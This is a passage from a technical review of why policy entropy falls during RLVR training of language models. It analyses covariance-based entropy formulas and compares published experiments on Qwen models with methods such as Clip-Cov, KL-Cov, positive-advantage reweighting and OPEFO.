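and under the vanilla gradient it is −0.052η. The natural-gradient average works out in general to −η Cov(log π, π), which can never be positive, because log π increases with π. A perfectly calibrated model therefore loses entropy on average under the natural gradient, except at prompts where all the answers it might give are equally likely. A decline in entropy is thus what one should expect from a good base model, and it needs no fault in the training method.

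### The effect of one sampled token

A training run never applies the average update directly. It draws a token a with advantage A and, as in the earlier single-draw example, changes that token's logit by ηA(1 − π(a)) and every other logit by −ηAπ(b). Putting these changes into the sum gives the effect of that one draw:

ΔH ≈ −ηA [ π(a)L(a) − S ], with S = Σ π(b)² L(b).

In the example, S is 0.171. For an advantage of +1, drawing "yes" lowers entropy by 0.141η, drawing "yep" raises it by 0.332η and drawing "no" raises it by 0.321η. An advantage of −1 reverses all three signs. These are the four cases that Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) name for individual tokens in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*. Rewarding a likely token (exploitation) or penalising an unlikely one (suppression) reduces entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token (exploration) or penalising a likely one (error-correction)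 increases it.

Rewarding a token can raise entropy even when its log-probability is slightly above average. This happens when π(a)L(a) is positive but smaller than S, which equals Cov(log π, π) and is never negative.

To recover the vanilla formula, weight each token's effect by the chance of drawing it:

Σ π(a) · (−ηA(a)) [ π(a)L(a) − S ] = −η Σ π(a)² L(a) A(a) + ηS Σ π(a)A(a).

The last sum is the average advantage, which is zero, so S drops out.

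The share of the entropy decline attributed to each token depends on how the method centres its rewards, though the total decline does not. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) writes the first-order change as a sum over the rewarded actions only, which amounts to using rewards of 1 and 0 in place of advantages. If "yes" is the only right answer, draws of "yes" account for the whole fall of 0.099η, since 0.7 × 0.141 = 0.099. With advantages, the same total comes from draws of "yes" (0.030η), "yep" (0.047η) and "no" (0.022η). Petrenko and colleagues similarly point out that the value subtracted from the rewards does not alter the exact expected change but does affect approximations to it.

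### A formula with a different weight

Hao and colleagues derive another first-order estimate, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, adopt it for training without reused samples:

ΔH ≈ −η Σ π(a) · (1 − π(a))² · L(a) A(a).

All three formulas average A·L under the policy and differ only in the weight inside the average. These weights differ greatly for actions with probability near 0 or near 1.

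| Token probability | Vanilla weight, π | Natural weight | Weight in Hao and Xu, (1 − π)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |

Both papers assume free logits, as Cui and colleagues do. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that a step on the sampled token barely changes the other tokens' logits, but that does not follow. For example, drawing "no" with an advantage of +1 raises its logit by 0.9η and also lowers the logit of "yes" by 0.7η.

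In the proof that Xu and colleagues reproduce, the square of 1 − π(a) comes from two sources. One factor is the derivative of the drawn token's log-probability with respect to its own logit. The other comes from subtracting the average logit change m. If only the drawn token's logit moves, m is π(a)Δz(a), and subtracting it leaves (1 − π(a))Δz(a). The proof then averages once over a, but the covariance is an average over all actions for one fixed update, while the training step is an average over which token the model draws. Keeping these two averages separate while holding the other logits fixed gives a weight of π(a)(1 − π(a)). Letting the other logits move as well gives π(a), the vanilla weight.

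Xu and colleagues apply the formula to each generated token, so the estimates for single draws can be compared directly. For an advantage of +1, their weight gives a fall of 0.040η for "yes", a rise of 0.517η for "yep" and a rise of 1.216η for "no", while the free-logit values were 0.141η, 0.332η and 0.321η. Only the signs agree, and the gap in size widens when the model is nearly certain. With two possible tokens at 0.99 and 0.01, drawing the likely one with an advantage of +1 lowers entropy by 0.00091η, about 200 times more than the (1 − π)² formula gives. Drawing the rare one raises entropy by 0.090η, about 50 times less than the formula gives. A method that ranks tokens by this formula will concentrate on rare tokens, whereas one that uses the vanilla weight will put much more emphasis on likely tokens with a high advantage.

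Neither weight follows for a real network. For any parameters, Petrenko and colleagues obtain

ΔH ≈ −η × average of A(a) L(b) u(a)·u(b),

where a and b are two independent draws from the policy and u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the weights. The inner product u(a)·u(b) measures how much a weight change that makes a likelier also makes b likelier. For free logits it equals 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise, minus π(a), minus π(b), plus Σ π². The last three terms each depend on at most one of the two draws, so they vanish when A and L average to zero, and the vanilla formula remains. In a transformer the inner products depend on the architecture and on everything the model has learned, and they need not resemble either weight. Hao and colleagues report that their estimate tracks measured entropy changes far better than a covariance estimate does, and the next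 section looks at that comparison.

### The tilted path loses entropy too

On the natural gradient's tilted path, π0 · exp(t·r) renormalised, the covariance formula is exact for infinitesimal steps, so entropy changes at the rate −Cov(log π, r). On this path log π is log π0 + t·r minus a constant, and the covariance separates into two parts:

Cov(log π, r) = Cov(log π0, r) + t · Var(r).

Both parts use averages taken under the current policy. The first measures how strongly the base model already preferred the rewarding answers. The second starts at zero and is then positive as long as the rewards still vary, because shifting probability towards rewarded answers creates a positive correlation between probability and reward, even if the base model had none.

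Suppose "no" is the only right answer and the base model gives it a low probability. The covariance on the path is then C(1 − C)(t − 1.67). Entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.99 nats while t is below 1.67, then falls towards zero as the probability of "no" approaches one. If "yes" and "yep" are both right, the covariance starts at 0.150 and stays positive. Entropy falls throughout, reaching 0.53 nats in the β → 0 limit, although the excess concentration is zero everywhere on this path.

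The KL penalty does not change the path the policy follows. With a penalty of strength β, the natural gradient changes each logit at a rate equal to the advantage of r − β log(π/π0). On the tilted path, r − β log(π/π0) equals (1 − βt′)r plus a constant, where t′ is how far along the path the policy has moved. The policy therefore moves more and more slowly and stops at t′ = 1/β, the tilted optimum.

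A positive covariance explains why entropy falls, but not whether it has fallen too far. Judging that requires breaking the covariance into parts. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) divide the vocabulary into connective or formatting tokens and content tokens. They prove that the first-order entropy change splits exactly into a part that moves probability between the two groups and a part that reshapes the distribution within each. If every token in a group has the same advantage, the natural gradient changes only the first part, while the vanilla gradient also sharpens the distribution within one group and spreads it out within the other. These results are limited to policies with free logits.

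The split works for any grouping. With right-or-wrong rewards, the right answers and the wrong answers form two groups, each with a constant advantage. When "yes" and "yep" are both right, the vanilla gradient lowers entropy at a rate of 0.032η. About 0.022η of this comes from moving probability off "no", and about 0.010η comes from widening the gap between "yes" and "yep". Under the natural gradient the second part is zero. Expected reward rises at 0.0134η under the vanilla gradient and at 0.09η under the natural one, so under both, the between-group part lowers entropy by 0.0167 nats for each percentage point of accuracy gained. The within-group part adds another 0.0073 nats under the vanilla gradient, which at the start of training is exactly the rate at which excess concentration builds up. This excess can't be identified from the total covariance, which is positive for both methods.

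### Where a first-order formula breaks down

The derivation assumed small logit changes. When only "no" is right, taking natural-gradient steps of different sizes shows how the approximation loses accuracy as the steps grow.

| Step size η | Entropy change from the formula | Actual entropy change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.150 | +0.147 |
| 3 | +0.450 | −0.019 |
| 5 | +0.750 | −0.552 |

The formula is still accurate for a step of 1. A step of 3 moves the policy so far past the point of greatest entropy that entropy falls, although the formula predicts a rise. For a step of 5, the formula gives an entropy of 1.55 nats, but three answers can have at most 1.10. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes such large steps more likely for rare successes, which are also the cases where the formula predicts a rise in entropy.

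The formula doesn't capture the fall in entropy at a uniform policy. All log-probabilities are equal there, so the covariance is zero for every update. But any update that changes the probabilities lowers entropy, because the uniform distribution has the highest entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues prove a bound that does not need small steps. If every token's new probability is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its old one, the new entropy is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the old entropy. GRPO's clipping is meant to keep probabilities in such a range, but it only removes the gradient of sampled tokens that have already left the range. Updates from other tokens can still push probabilities further through the shared weights, so clipping alone does not guarantee the bound.

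Cui and colleagues' general statement applies the formula token by token and averages over the prefixes the model visits. This is a second approximation, because an update also changes how often the model reaches each prefix. Suppose a model opens its response in one of two ways with equal probability. The first opening fixes the next token, and the second leads to a coin flip between two tokens. An update then raises the probability of the first opening to 0.6 and leaves the distributions after each opening unchanged. The token-by-token formula predicts no change in entropy, because the two openings had equal log-probabilities and the covariance there is therefore zero. But the entropy of the whole response falls from 1.04 to 0.95 nats, mostly because the model now reaches the coin flip less often. Treating each complete response as a single action removes most of the error. The three responses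 had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the update favoured the most likely one, so the covariance gives a fall of 0.07 nats, compared with the true 0.09.

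## Does the covariance formula describe real language models?

Entropy falls quickly in most training runs that do nothing to prevent it, but it is harder to establish whether the covariance formula explains the decline. The identity ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz) also holds for language models when steps are small, though researchers rarely record the logit changes Δz. They substitute A or π·A, which assumes that each logit can change independently and that training uses plain gradient steps. Two teams have compared the substituted formulas with measured entropy in Qwen models and got opposite results.

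### How quickly entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. Each run lasted 2,400 gradient steps, by default without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the shares were 94% and 93%.

Accuracy also tracked entropy closely. A curve with two fitted constants, accuracy = b − a·exp(H), matched more than 200 measurements per run. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two methods that estimate advantages differently, RLOO and PRIME, all produced the same curve. This is less surprising given that, with free logits, the vanilla and natural gradients each move a policy along a fixed path from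 its starting point, and on a fixed path accuracy determines entropy. The shared curve suggests that the three methods follow much the same path, but it doesn't identify that path.

A run can also improve without the loss of entropy that the curve describes. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adaptive entropy bonus to hold the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting value. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of a run whose entropy collapsed.

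### The test on Qwen2.5-7B

Cui and colleagues tested the vanilla formula directly by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, drawing fresh responses for every update. They treated each whole response as one action, computed the covariance over each prompt's sampled group, and averaged the results over the batch. The covariance was large and positive early on, when entropy fell fastest, then settled at a lower positive level as the decline slowed. The covariance and the rate of entropy decline thus followed curves of similar shape, which falls short of the exact match claimed in the paper's abstract. This is modest evidence for the formula, since any two quantities that start high and level off will look alike.

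Treating a whole response as one action also means working with extremely small probabilities. At 0.25 nats per token, a 500-token response has a log-probability of about −125, so its probability is below 10⁻⁵⁴. The vanilla formula multiplies the advantage by that probability, so the covariance would be practically zero, and a model with a separate free logit for every possible response would effectively never learn.

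Cui and colleagues divide each response's log-probability by its length. If π is also computed from this normalised value, it becomes a typical per-token probability and barely varies between responses. Suppose four of eight responses are right, with an average log-probability of −0.22 per token, and four are wrong, with −0.28. Then π is about 0.78, and GRPO's advantages are +1 for the right responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The covariance of log-probability with A is 0.030, and with π·A it is 0.023. The two differ by a nearly constant factor, so the test can't distinguish the vanilla formula from the natural one.

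Normalising by length can even reverse the sign of the covariance. If the right responses are 800 tokens long and the wrong ones 400, their total log-probabilities are −176 and −112. The wrong responses are then more likely, so the covariance without normalisation is negative. The normalised covariance is a sensible measure of whether confident responses tend to be right, but it isn't the quantity in the theorem.

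Cui and colleagues also report token-level values from the first training step. To compute each value, they subtract the batch averages from the token's log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two differences. The values averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 0.152 over the highest half, so they must have averaged about −0.146 over the lowest half. The top 0.2% of tokens, with an average of 3.1, contributed about 0.006 to the overall mean, twice the mean itself. The positive covariance is therefore a small difference between large contributions of opposite sign, which makes it hard to estimate from one batch.

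Cui and colleagues also describe the batch average as the covariance in the natural-gradient formula, but that formula compares only tokens competing at the same prefix, while the batch average also compares tokens at different prefixes. Suppose the next token is certain at half of all positions, and two tokens are equally likely at the other half. The possible tokens at each position are then equally likely, so the formula gives no change in entropy. But if right responses have an advantage of +1 and 60% of their positions are certain, while wrong responses have an advantage of −1 and 40% are certain, the batch covariance is 0.07. It is positive only because right responses contain more of the certain positions.

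This may matter for the comparison by Hao and colleagues, whose estimate tracked measured entropy changes far better than a covariance estimate did. Their estimate centres each token's log-probability by subtracting the average at its own prefix. If the covariance estimate pooled tokens across the batch, part of their estimate's advantage could come from this centring. The two estimates also weight tokens differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the (1 − π)² weight is right.

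### Why the covariance starts out positive

Cui and colleagues attribute the positive covariance to calibration, meaning that a base model already gives better answers higher probability. The calibrated example in the last section showed that this is enough to lower entropy on average.

Their results by difficulty fit the explanation. They sorted prompts into three groups by the share of correct responses and found larger covariance on the easier ones. In the earlier covariance formula for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the factor C(1 − C) into its square root, which is 0.3 at both 90% and 10% accuracy. If the covariance is larger at 90% than at 10%, the gap between right and wrong responses must therefore be wider at 90%. For the covariance at 90% to exceed that at 50%, where the square root is 0.5, the gap would have to be more than 1.67 times as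 wide.

Jin and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher log-probability per token than its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both log-probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed in the same way. A narrower gap lowers the covariance, the main quantity in the formula. This is consistent with the decline in covariance that Cui and colleagues saw during training, although the two papers disagree about the formula itself.

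The explanation doesn't require the model to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives one answer probability 0.99 and another 0.01. Under the natural gradient, the covariance is +0.0455 when the likely answer is right and −0.0455 when it is wrong. If the likely answer is right only 60% of the time, the model is badly overconfident, but the average covariance is still +0.009 and entropy still falls. With two possible answers at fixed probabilities, entropy falls on average as long as the likelier answer is right more than half the time.

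### The weak correlations in Jin's experiments

Jin and colleagues reran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B under five settings, using about 17,000 mathematics prompts, 16 responses per prompt and about 400 training steps. They recorded the fall in entropy and both covariances at each step, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the fall in entropy and each covariance. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when their orders are opposite. If the formulas described training well, the correlations would be clearly positive.

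| Setting | Correlation using Cov(log π, π·Â) | Correlation using Cov(log π, Â) |
|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | −0.036 | −0.051 |
| Four updates per batch | −0.079 | −0.084 |
| Four updates, only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | −0.045 | +0.008 |
| Four updates, only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | −0.203 | +0.048 |
| Four updates, positive advantages reweighted to steer entropy | +0.018 | +0.027 |

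Six of the ten values are negative. If the 400 steps were independent, chance would often produce correlations as large as ±0.1, so nine of the values are compatible with no relationship. The exception, −0.203, has the opposite sign from what the formula predicts.

Noise is probably part of the explanation. In the one-update run, entropy fell from about 0.366 to 0.118, or roughly 0.0006 per step on average, but the plotted single-step changes range from a rise of about 0.02 to a fall of about 0.04. If each entropy value is measured on that step's own batch of prompts, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, most of this variation comes from which prompts were in the batch. If the true fall had a standard deviation of 0.001 across steps and the measurement noise had one of 0.01, even a perfect formula would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the measured changes.

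Differences in prompts between batches could also push the correlation below zero. Cui and colleagues found higher covariance on easier prompts. If easier prompts also have lower entropy, an easy batch has high covariance and low entropy, and the next batch will tend to have higher entropy. High covariance would then precede an apparent rise in entropy. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of prompts before and after every update would remove this effect.

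Jin and colleagues hypothesize a different cause, the optimizer. The derivation assumes stochastic gradient descent, in which the weights move in proportion to the current gradient. They trained with AdamW, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it, weight by weight, by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. None of the five settings tests this hypothesis.

AdamW's running average could by itself weaken the step-by-step correlation between covariance and entropy change. At the usual setting, the newest gradient gets a weight of 10% and earlier gradients get the rest. If the covariance fluctuates independently from batch to batch and entropy responds to the running average, the correlation between the current covariance and the current entropy change is at most about 0.44. The division by gradient size matters too, because a batch with twice the gradient doesn't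 move the weights twice as far.

Yet a different optimiser need not break the link between covariance and entropy. On its first step with free logits, exact gradients and right-or-wrong rewards, AdamW divides each gradient by its own size. Apart from the effect of its small weight decay, every right answer's logit therefore rises by the learning rate and every wrong answer's logit falls by the same amount. Up to a constant added to all logits, this is the natural gradient with twice the step size, so the natural-gradient formula would describe the step very well. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy change per unit of learning rate is −0.62, +0.32 or +0.30 when the first, second or third answer is right, exactly double the natural-gradient values. This holds only for free logits, because in a network AdamW rescales the gradients of the shared weights,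 not those of the logits.

Cui and colleagues also trained with veRL, the framework that Jin and colleagues used, so any optimiser mismatch probably affected both studies. Repeating the runs with plain gradient steps would test this explanation. A second test would be to record the actual logit changes at fixed prefixes and compute Cov(log π, Δz), which should match the entropy change for small steps whatever the optimiser. If it did while the advantage-based covariances still failed, the error would come from substituting advantages for logit changes.

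### What shared weights do to the formula

The general result of Petrenko and colleagues shows what the substitution leaves out. It averages A(a) L(b) u(a)·u(b) over pairs of tokens a and b, where u is a token's *score vector*, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. In a language model the pairs span all prefixes, so a and b may come from different prompts.

This reduces to one of the simple formulas if three conditions hold:

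- Score vectors at different prefixes have an inner product of zero, so training at one prefix leaves all the others alone.
- At a single prefix, the inner product of two different tokens contains only terms that depend on one of the tokens. Such terms drop out of the average, as they do with free logits.
- A token's inner product with itself contains one further term, w(a), with a known form.

The entropy change is then −η Σ π(a)² w(a) L(a) A(a). Setting w to 1 gives the vanilla formula, and setting it to 1/π(a) gives the natural one. The (1 − π)² weight that Hao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use corresponds to w = (1 − π)²/π. These formulas are different guesses about the geometry of a network's gradients. An adaptive optimiser's per-weight rescaling also enters the inner product, so even free logits would not guarantee w = 1.

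A transformer is unlikely to meet the first condition. A batch of 4,096 responses with 500 tokens each contains about two million tokens and therefore about four trillion pairs, of which only about two million pair a token with itself. Even a slight similarity between score vectors at different prefixes can therefore outweigh the terms that the simple formulas keep, if that similarity correlates with the advantages and log-probabilities.

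When prompts share parameters, entropy can rise even if the advantage-based covariance implies that it should fall. Consider a model that answers "A" with probability 0.9 and "B" with 0.1 on one prompt, where only "A" is right. On a second prompt, it answers "A" with probability 0.2 and "B" with 0.8, and the checker accepts both. With free logits, the vanilla gradient lowers entropy by 0.036η on the first prompt and leaves it unchanged on the second. If training can adjust only one shared bias for "A" and one for "B", the update raises "A" by 0.09η and lowers "B" by 0.09η on both prompts. Entropy then falls by 0.036η on the first prompt and rises by 0.040η on the second, so the total rises by 0.004η. The advantage-based covariance is still positive on the first prompt and zero on the second, which would imply a fall in the total. The original identity gives the correct entropy change on both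 prompts if we use the actual logit changes.

Some parameter sharing may help preserve variety. A transformer computes each token's logit by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for that token, and words with similar uses often have similar stored vectors. An update that reinforces "yes" may therefore also raise the logit of "yep", so the gap between them would widen more slowly. Neither simple formula can represent this, since both assume that tokens interact only through the softmax.

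Even if the covariance matched the total entropy change, it wouldn't show which tokens lost variety. In September 2026, Papamichalis and Ruane proposed separating connective or formatting tokens from content tokens, which helps answer this. Suppose the next token is "So" with probability 0.5, "Thus" with 0.2, "12" with 0.2 and "15" with 0.1. If the two connectives have an advantage of +0.3 and the two numbers −0.7, the natural gradient lowers entropy at a rate of 0.186η. All of that fall comes from the model writing a connective more often at this point. The odds of "12" against "15" and of "So" against "Thus" don't change. The covariances reported by Cui and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues are totals over all kinds of tokens, so they don't distinguish a change in phrasing from a loss of alternative answers.

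### Entropy falls without sample reuse

GRPO runs often update the model several times on one batch. After the first update, the responses no longer come from the current policy, but the covariance formulas assume they do. Xu and colleagues tested whether this mismatch causes entropy collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with eight updates per batch and once with a single update on the full batch. The two entropy curves were very similar, starting near 0.25 nats, dropping sharply in the first 50 steps and soon coming close to zero. So reusing samples isn't necessary for entropy collapse.

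In the experiments of Jin and colleagues on the same base model, the number of updates per batch had a much larger effect. Entropy ended at 0.118 with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Learning rates may account for the difference between the studies. Jin and colleagues kept the other settings fixed, so their one-update run took a quarter as many steps as the four-update run, with steps of the same size. Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate of the one-update run from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.83 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of √8. Because AdamW's step length depends mostly on the learning rate, the increase partly made up for the missing updates. Reusing each batch seems to speed the decline in entropy largely by adding steps.

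Xu and colleagues also summed the estimated entropy effect of every token, using the (1 − π)² formula. The sum was strongly negative in the first 50 steps, then approached zero. Because the formula gives likely tokens almost no weight, the negative sum mainly reflects rare tokens appearing more heavily in penalised responses than in rewarded ones. This supports the calibration explanation but is weak evidence of the true size of the entropy change.

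Another experiment by Jin and colleagues fits the formula less well. They trained one model only on tokens with advantages of zero or more and another only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. With exact gradients and right-or-wrong rewards, training on the rewarded responses alone gives 1 − C times the full update, and training on the penalised ones alone gives C times the full update. Both updates point in the same direction, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall in both runs. Entropy fell from about 0.366 to 0.015 in the first run but rose to 0.884 in the second.

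Clipping is a likely reason. These runs made four updates per batch, and GRPO's clipping removed a token's contribution to the gradient once its probability had moved 20% in the intended direction. A penalised token at 0.01 reaches that limit after its logit falls by about 0.22, and one at 0.99 after a fall of about 3.3. Penalties on likely tokens, which raise entropy, therefore continue long after those on rare tokens have stopped. Clipping has the opposite effect on rewards, favouring lower entropy, because a token at 0.99 can never gain 20% and a rare token gains it almost at once. Removing the clipping left entropy at 0.067, higher than the 0.018 of the default setting but still far below the start, so clipping is not the only cause of the decline.

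### Entropy can also rise

On-policy policy-gradient training can raise entropy as well as lower it. Cui and colleagues come close to ruling out a rise when they explain in their abstract why entropy would fall monotonically, but they also note there that a rare action with a high advantage raises entropy. For right-or-wrong rewards under the natural gradient, the earlier formula gives a rise in entropy whenever the right answers are less likely on average than the wrong ones.

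Such a rise may not last, as the earlier example with "no" as the only right answer showed, so a measurement late in training can show a decline even though entropy rose early on. With many right answers, the rise can be permanent. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and ten equally likely right answers share the remaining 0.1. Entropy starts at 0.56 nats and approaches 2.30 as the wrong answer disappears. Even the vanilla gradient would produce this lasting rise, because right answers that start with exactly equal probabilities keep equal probabilities.

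Jin and colleagues recorded rises in full training runs too. Entropy reached 0.539 when they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, compared with 0.018 under the default. That run and the penalties-only run both reused each batch four times, so neither tests strictly on-policy training. Entropy fell in the runs by Xu and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues that made only one update per batch. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already favoured its correct responses on mathematics problems. A base model that confidently prefers wrong answers would be a fairer test of whether on-policy training can raise entropy, because the formula predicts an initial rise for such a model.

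## Does holding back high-covariance tokens stop the decline?

If the covariance formula identifies the tokens that lower entropy, weakening the updates on those tokens should slow the decline. Several teams have tried this. Higher entropy would support the claim that the chosen tokens cause the decline, but it would not show that the decline was limiting accuracy. Nor would higher accuracy show that the model had regained correct answers it had stopped giving. The experiments support these three claims to very different degrees.

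### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues built two methods on the natural-gradient version of the formula. Both start from the token-level covariance described in the last section, which is the product of a token's log-probability and its advantage, each minus its batch average. On the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, these values were extremely uneven.

| Tokens, ranked by value | Mean value |
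|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.65 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.11 |
| Top 2% | 1.39 |
| Top 20% | 0.35 |
| All | 0.003 |

Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with covariance between 1 and 5, totaling 0.02% of the batch, and sets their gradients to zero. All other tokens contribute to the update as usual.

KL-Cov ranks the tokens by covariance and selects the top 0.2% for the 7B model or the top 0.02% for the 32B model. These tokens still receive their reward update, but the loss adds a penalty for moving their probability away from what it was when the model generated the batch. Despite the method's name, the published pseudocode computes this penalty as the absolute change in log-probability. The penalty is zero until the probability has moved, so it does nothing in the first of the eight updates on each batch. After that, it pulls the token back with a constant strength of 1, while the reward pushes with a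 strength roughly equal to the size of the advantage. A token with an advantage of −1 therefore stays near its old probability, while one with an advantage of −2.65 can fall to about 38% of it.

Both methods kept entropy much higher than plain GRPO did. When plain GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. Zeroing more tokens in Clip-Cov, or increasing the penalty coefficient in KL-Cov, raised entropy further, which is good evidence that the interventions themselves cause the change.

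Accuracy also rose, and it rose more for the larger model. The averages Cui and colleagues report differ from the simple means of their seven benchmark scores, so the table gives both.

| Model and average | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, as printed | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| 7B, plain mean | 39.1 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 32B, as printed | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| 32B, plain mean | 45.2 | 50.6 | 51.6 |

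The plain means rank the two methods in the opposite order on the 7B model. On the 32B model, about two thirds of KL-Cov's gain comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where scores rose by about 15 points each. Each test has only 30 problems, and the results table has no error bars.

### Which tokens have the highest covariance?

Cui and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to likely tokens with high advantages, but the covariances of such tokens cannot reach the values that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on. A token's log-probability is at most zero, so it can exceed the batch average by no more than the average entropy per token. With eight responses per prompt, GRPO's largest possible advantage is about 2.65, reached when one response is right and seven are wrong. If entropy starts at 0.25 to 0.37 nats, as it did in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, a likely token in a right answer has a covariance of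 at most about 0.66 to 0.98, below Clip-Cov's lower limit of 1. A covariance of 5.65 would require an average entropy of 2.1 nats.

The high values must therefore come from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, where both factors are negative. With an advantage of −1 and an average entropy of 0.3 nats, a token has a value of 5.65 if its probability was about 0.0026. So Clip-Cov mostly cancels penalties on unlikely tokens in wrong answers. This fits the mechanism, because penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy, but it differs from restraining a model that is growing too confident in its right answers.

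The large effect of rare draws on entropy helps explain how so few tokens can matter. In the earlier two-token example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, one draw of the rare token changes entropy 99 times as much as one draw of the likely token with the same advantage. The two kinds of draw nearly cancel on average, so removing a few rare draws that move entropy in one direction can change whether it rises or falls overall.

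The first-step values give a rough prediction of the effect's size. Clip-Cov removes 0.02% of tokens, with values between 1 and 5, which together contribute between 0.0002 and 0.001 to the overall mean of 0.003. By the natural-gradient formula, removing them would slow the decline by 7% to 33%, which is not enough to stop it. The effect could grow later in training, because the total covariance falls while Clip-Cov continues to remove the same share of tokens. For KL-Cov on the 7B model, the selected tokens contribute twice the overall mean, so freezing them completely would make the remaining covariance negative, and entropy should rise. These predictions all rely on the batch covariance, which is a weakness because it compares tokens at different prefixes.

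### An independent rerun with a random control

Jin and colleagues reran both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. They added a control that zeroed the gradients of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, removing the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov. The table also includes the team's own methods, described below. The last two columns give averages over five mathematics benchmarks for two measures: mean accuracy over 64 attempts per problem, and Pass@64, the share of problems the model solved at least once in those attempts.

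| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, four updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Random positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |

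Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised final entropy about elevenfold, in line with the original result. The random control raised it about threefold, which is surprising because dropping tokens at random should hardly change an update if Jin and colleagues kept Clip-Cov's original share of 0.02%. The threefold gap may mostly reflect variation between runs, which is easy to get when entropy is this close to zero. Clip-Cov's final entropy was still about 3.6 times that of the random control, which favours the covariance criterion.

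The control doesn't isolate the effect of that criterion, though, because it takes tokens only from rewarded responses, while Clip-Cov's tokens come almost entirely from penalised ones. Zeroing random tokens in wrong answers, or random rare tokens, would separate the effect of the covariance value from the effect of penalising less.

KL-Cov is also confounded because its pseudocode drops GRPO's clipping for every token, not only the selected ones. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, removing clipping alone raised final entropy to 0.067. If their rerun of KL-Cov followed the published code, the penalty accounts for only the remaining threefold increase.

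### Three other ways to change the updates

Jin and colleagues propose *positive-advantage reweighting*, which multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1 and leaves the loss on tokens with negative advantages unchanged. In the entropy-guided version, the weight starts at 0. After each step it rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above 0.2 nats, and falls by 0.05 otherwise. This held entropy near its target and gave the highest mathematics accuracy in the table, although the lead over plain GRPO is only 0.7 points. Two simpler schedules, which raise the weight during training, ended with accuracies of 44.9 and 45.1.

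This method tests the covariance formula less directly than it seems. Under exact gradients, rewarded and penalised responses push the policy in the same direction, so reweighting one group should slow the decline without changing its path. But Jin and colleagues found that entropy rose when the weight was low, as it did in their penalties-only run. Clipping is again a likely reason.

Xu and colleagues train with a single update per batch and call their method OPEFO. For every generated token, they estimate how much its update will change entropy, using the formula with the (1 − π)² weight. They add up the estimated falls, D, and the estimated rises, I, and compute

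λ = (D − I) / (D + I).

Updates that raise entropy are then multiplied by 1 + λ and updates that lower it by 1 − λ. If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the estimated net change in entropy is zero. The objective contains no entropy bonus.

In practice the correction is tiny. When Xu and colleagues compared their method with a fixed λ, they set it to 0.001, the average over training. At that value, the falls exceed the rises by only about 0.2%. Since λ also stayed positive, it can't have been above 0.01 on more than a tenth of the steps. Measured entropy still stayed steady, which would fit a decline that comes from a small imbalance between two large flows. But the (1 − π)² weight can misstate a single token's effect by a factor of 50 or more, so balancing the estimates to a fraction of a percent doesn't mean that the true effects balance.

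Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks suggests that most of the gain has a different cause. For Qwen3-4B, the table gives the means of the benchmark scores for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov because the printed averages (48.9 and 49.2) don't match them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, one update | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 50.3 |
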